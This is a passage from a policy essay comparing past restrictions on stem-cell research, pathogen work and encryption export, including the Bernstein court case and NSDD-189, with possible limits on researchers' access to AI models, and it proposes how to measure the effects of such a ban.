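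The size of the effect also depends on the comparison. When Furman and colleagues compared the field with research on adult and animal stem cells, they found a shortfall only in 2002 and 2003. They trust this comparison less because scientists could easily switch between the two fields. If many did, the US lost less stem-cell research overall than the main results suggest, though it lost more of the kind that scientists most wanted to do. Counting citations to 16 papers would also miss work that started from completely new ideas.

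The nearest equivalent in AI would be a condition on government money, like the proposal from two House committees to ban Chinese models in government contract work. If Congress extended that ban to research grants, a university with generous donors could buy separate computers and keep studying Chinese models such as Qwen, but a state university that relied on federal grants would have to stop. The stem-cell case suggests that total American output would fall and then partly recover, with a larger share of the work done at rich universities. The pathogen laws didn't shift work toward rich universities, perhaps because the government was distributing new money widely at the same time.

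A restriction on closed models would be harder to get round than the stem-cell policy. Harvard's donors could pay for new cell lines, but researchers can't buy a copy of Claude's weights unless Anthropic agrees to sell one. The stem-cell policy also let Americans work with laboratories in Israel or Singapore, which had their own cells. Foreign universities would be less help with research on Claude, because they have no copy of the model and, under a rule like the June letter, would lose access before Americans did.

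The comparison looks worse for AI because models change so quickly. The deepest part of the shortfall in stem-cell research lasted about three years, and the cells were just as worth studying at the end of it. Anthropic went from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos 5 in about nine months. An outside group that spent three years finding new money or new partners would return to a different generation of models, and what it could have learned about the older ones might be of little use to anyone deciding whether to release the next.

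### Encryption in the 1990s

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein invented an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper, in source code (the human-readable text of a program) and in a set of instructions in plain English. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish them. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to "export" any of the three. It did not say that he was free to publish the paper until June 1995, after he had sued.

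In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, whose rules were hardly easier to follow. A professor could print source code in a book but needed a licence to send the same code abroad on a floppy disk. Posting it on a website open to foreigners also counted as an export. The code for the encryption program Snuffle filled fewer than four printed pages, so someone abroad with a printed copy could have typed it in quickly.

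Bernstein won in the district court in August 1997. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ordered the government not to enforce the rules against him or against anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program. Two weeks later she suspended the order while the government appealed, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records.

In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with her by two votes to one. The judges in the majority objected to the licensing system for three reasons:

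- It applied directly to scientific expression, because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas much as mathematicians use equations.
- Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought that an export conflicted with national security or foreign policy, which is hardly a limit at all.
- An application could wait forever once officials had referred it to the President, and no court could review a refusal.

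The majority deliberately left a lot undecided. It did not hold that all software is speech, and it gave no opinion on object code, the machine-readable version that a computer runs. It also didn't decide how strong a justification the government would need for a clearer rule. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought that source code was mainly a tool, and that most people who exported it wanted to encrypt messages, not discuss the mathematics. He would have let Bernstein challenge how the rules applied to him, but would not have struck them down for everyone.

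This narrow victory lasted only until September 1999, when a larger group of judges agreed to rehear the case and the court withdrew the May opinion (Ninth Circuit, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). Before they could hear it, the government changed its rules to let people export publicly available encryption source code without a licence from January 2000, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Bernstein argued that the new rules still violated the First Amendment and amended his complaint in 2002. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States (District Court of California)* still treats Judge Patel's 1997 ruling as the leading case on encryption and free speech, but a district court's decision doesn't bind other courts.

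There is no count for cryptography like the ones for pathogens and stem cells. The best evidence of lost research comes from sworn statements that Bernstein gave the court. One academic, Peter Junger, said he had censored his own work for fear of breaking the rules. Companies that sold encryption told the National Research Council that they had good reason not to criticise officials whose approval they needed. Researchers in the AI companies' approved-user programmes are in a similar position, because they need approval from companies they might criticise.

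These statements show that the rules discouraged some people, but not how many. The Ninth Circuit also observed that civilian cryptography had flourished over the previous 20 years, though the export controls were in force for most of that time. The court record doesn't show whether the field would have grown even faster without them, whether research moved abroad, or whether it became concentrated in fewer universities.

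Encryption controls are a good comparison for a rule that stops academics from publishing their own models, because weights are as easy to copy as code. But researchers couldn't use the exception for printed books, since a model with 70 billion parameters would fill 140 million pages at 500 numbers to a page. People also don't read weights the way cryptographers read Bernstein's four pages, so his free-speech argument is harder to apply to them.

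Bernstein's case is a poor comparison for closed models. He wanted to publish something he had written himself, and only the government was stopping him, whereas outside researchers also need the developer's consent to study these models.

At least four and a half years also passed between his lawsuit and the new rules. If a researcher sued over access to a particular AI model, the developer would probably retire the model before the appeal was over.

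### Does US policy protect fundamental research?

Since 1985 the US has had a general policy on restricting scientific research, National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). President Reagan signed it during the Cold War, when officials worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American universities. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. Fundamental research means basic and applied research whose results scientists normally publish and share widely, unlike the private work of companies. If national security requires secrecy, the government should normally classify the research. It should not restrict unclassified fundamental research unless a statute provides for it.

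The encryption case shows how much that exception can matter. The Commerce Department's export rules exempted software that resulted from fundamental research, but the Ninth Circuit noted that this exemption didn't apply to encryption software. Bernstein had to go to court even though he was an academic who wanted to share his results with other academics, which the directive is supposed to protect.

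For AI safety, NSDD-189 helps most with publication. If a university group finds a new way to detect lying in an open-weight model and an official asks it to keep the method quiet, the group can cite the directive. The directive helps much less with access because, like the exemption in the export regulations, it covers results and not materials, so a microbiologist couldn't use it to demand anthrax. Work inside AI companies mostly falls outside the directive's definition of fundamental research, since the companies keep much of it private.

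### Could somebody run the same kind of study on AI?

The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 would be a bad subject for a similar study because it was so short and left no unaffected users for comparison. A lasting ban on Chinese models in federally funded research would work much better because it would have a start date and would affect American universities but not European ones.

The difficult part would be choosing the comparison. Papers that use Meta's Llama models would probably be a poor choice, because American researchers who had to give up Qwen would be likely to switch to Llama. Llama papers would then increase because of the ban, and the loss would look bigger than it was. The same problem made Furman and colleagues distrust their comparison with other stem cells. A better choice might be a branch of machine learning that makes little use of language models, as long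 as American and European work in it had been growing at similar rates before the ban.

Whoever runs the study should also collect figures on grants and computing costs. If Dias and colleagues had counted only papers and authors, they would have concluded that the pathogen laws came with a boom in research and missed the rise in cost per paper. Universities could help by recording the staff time they spend on compliance from the day a rule takes effect.
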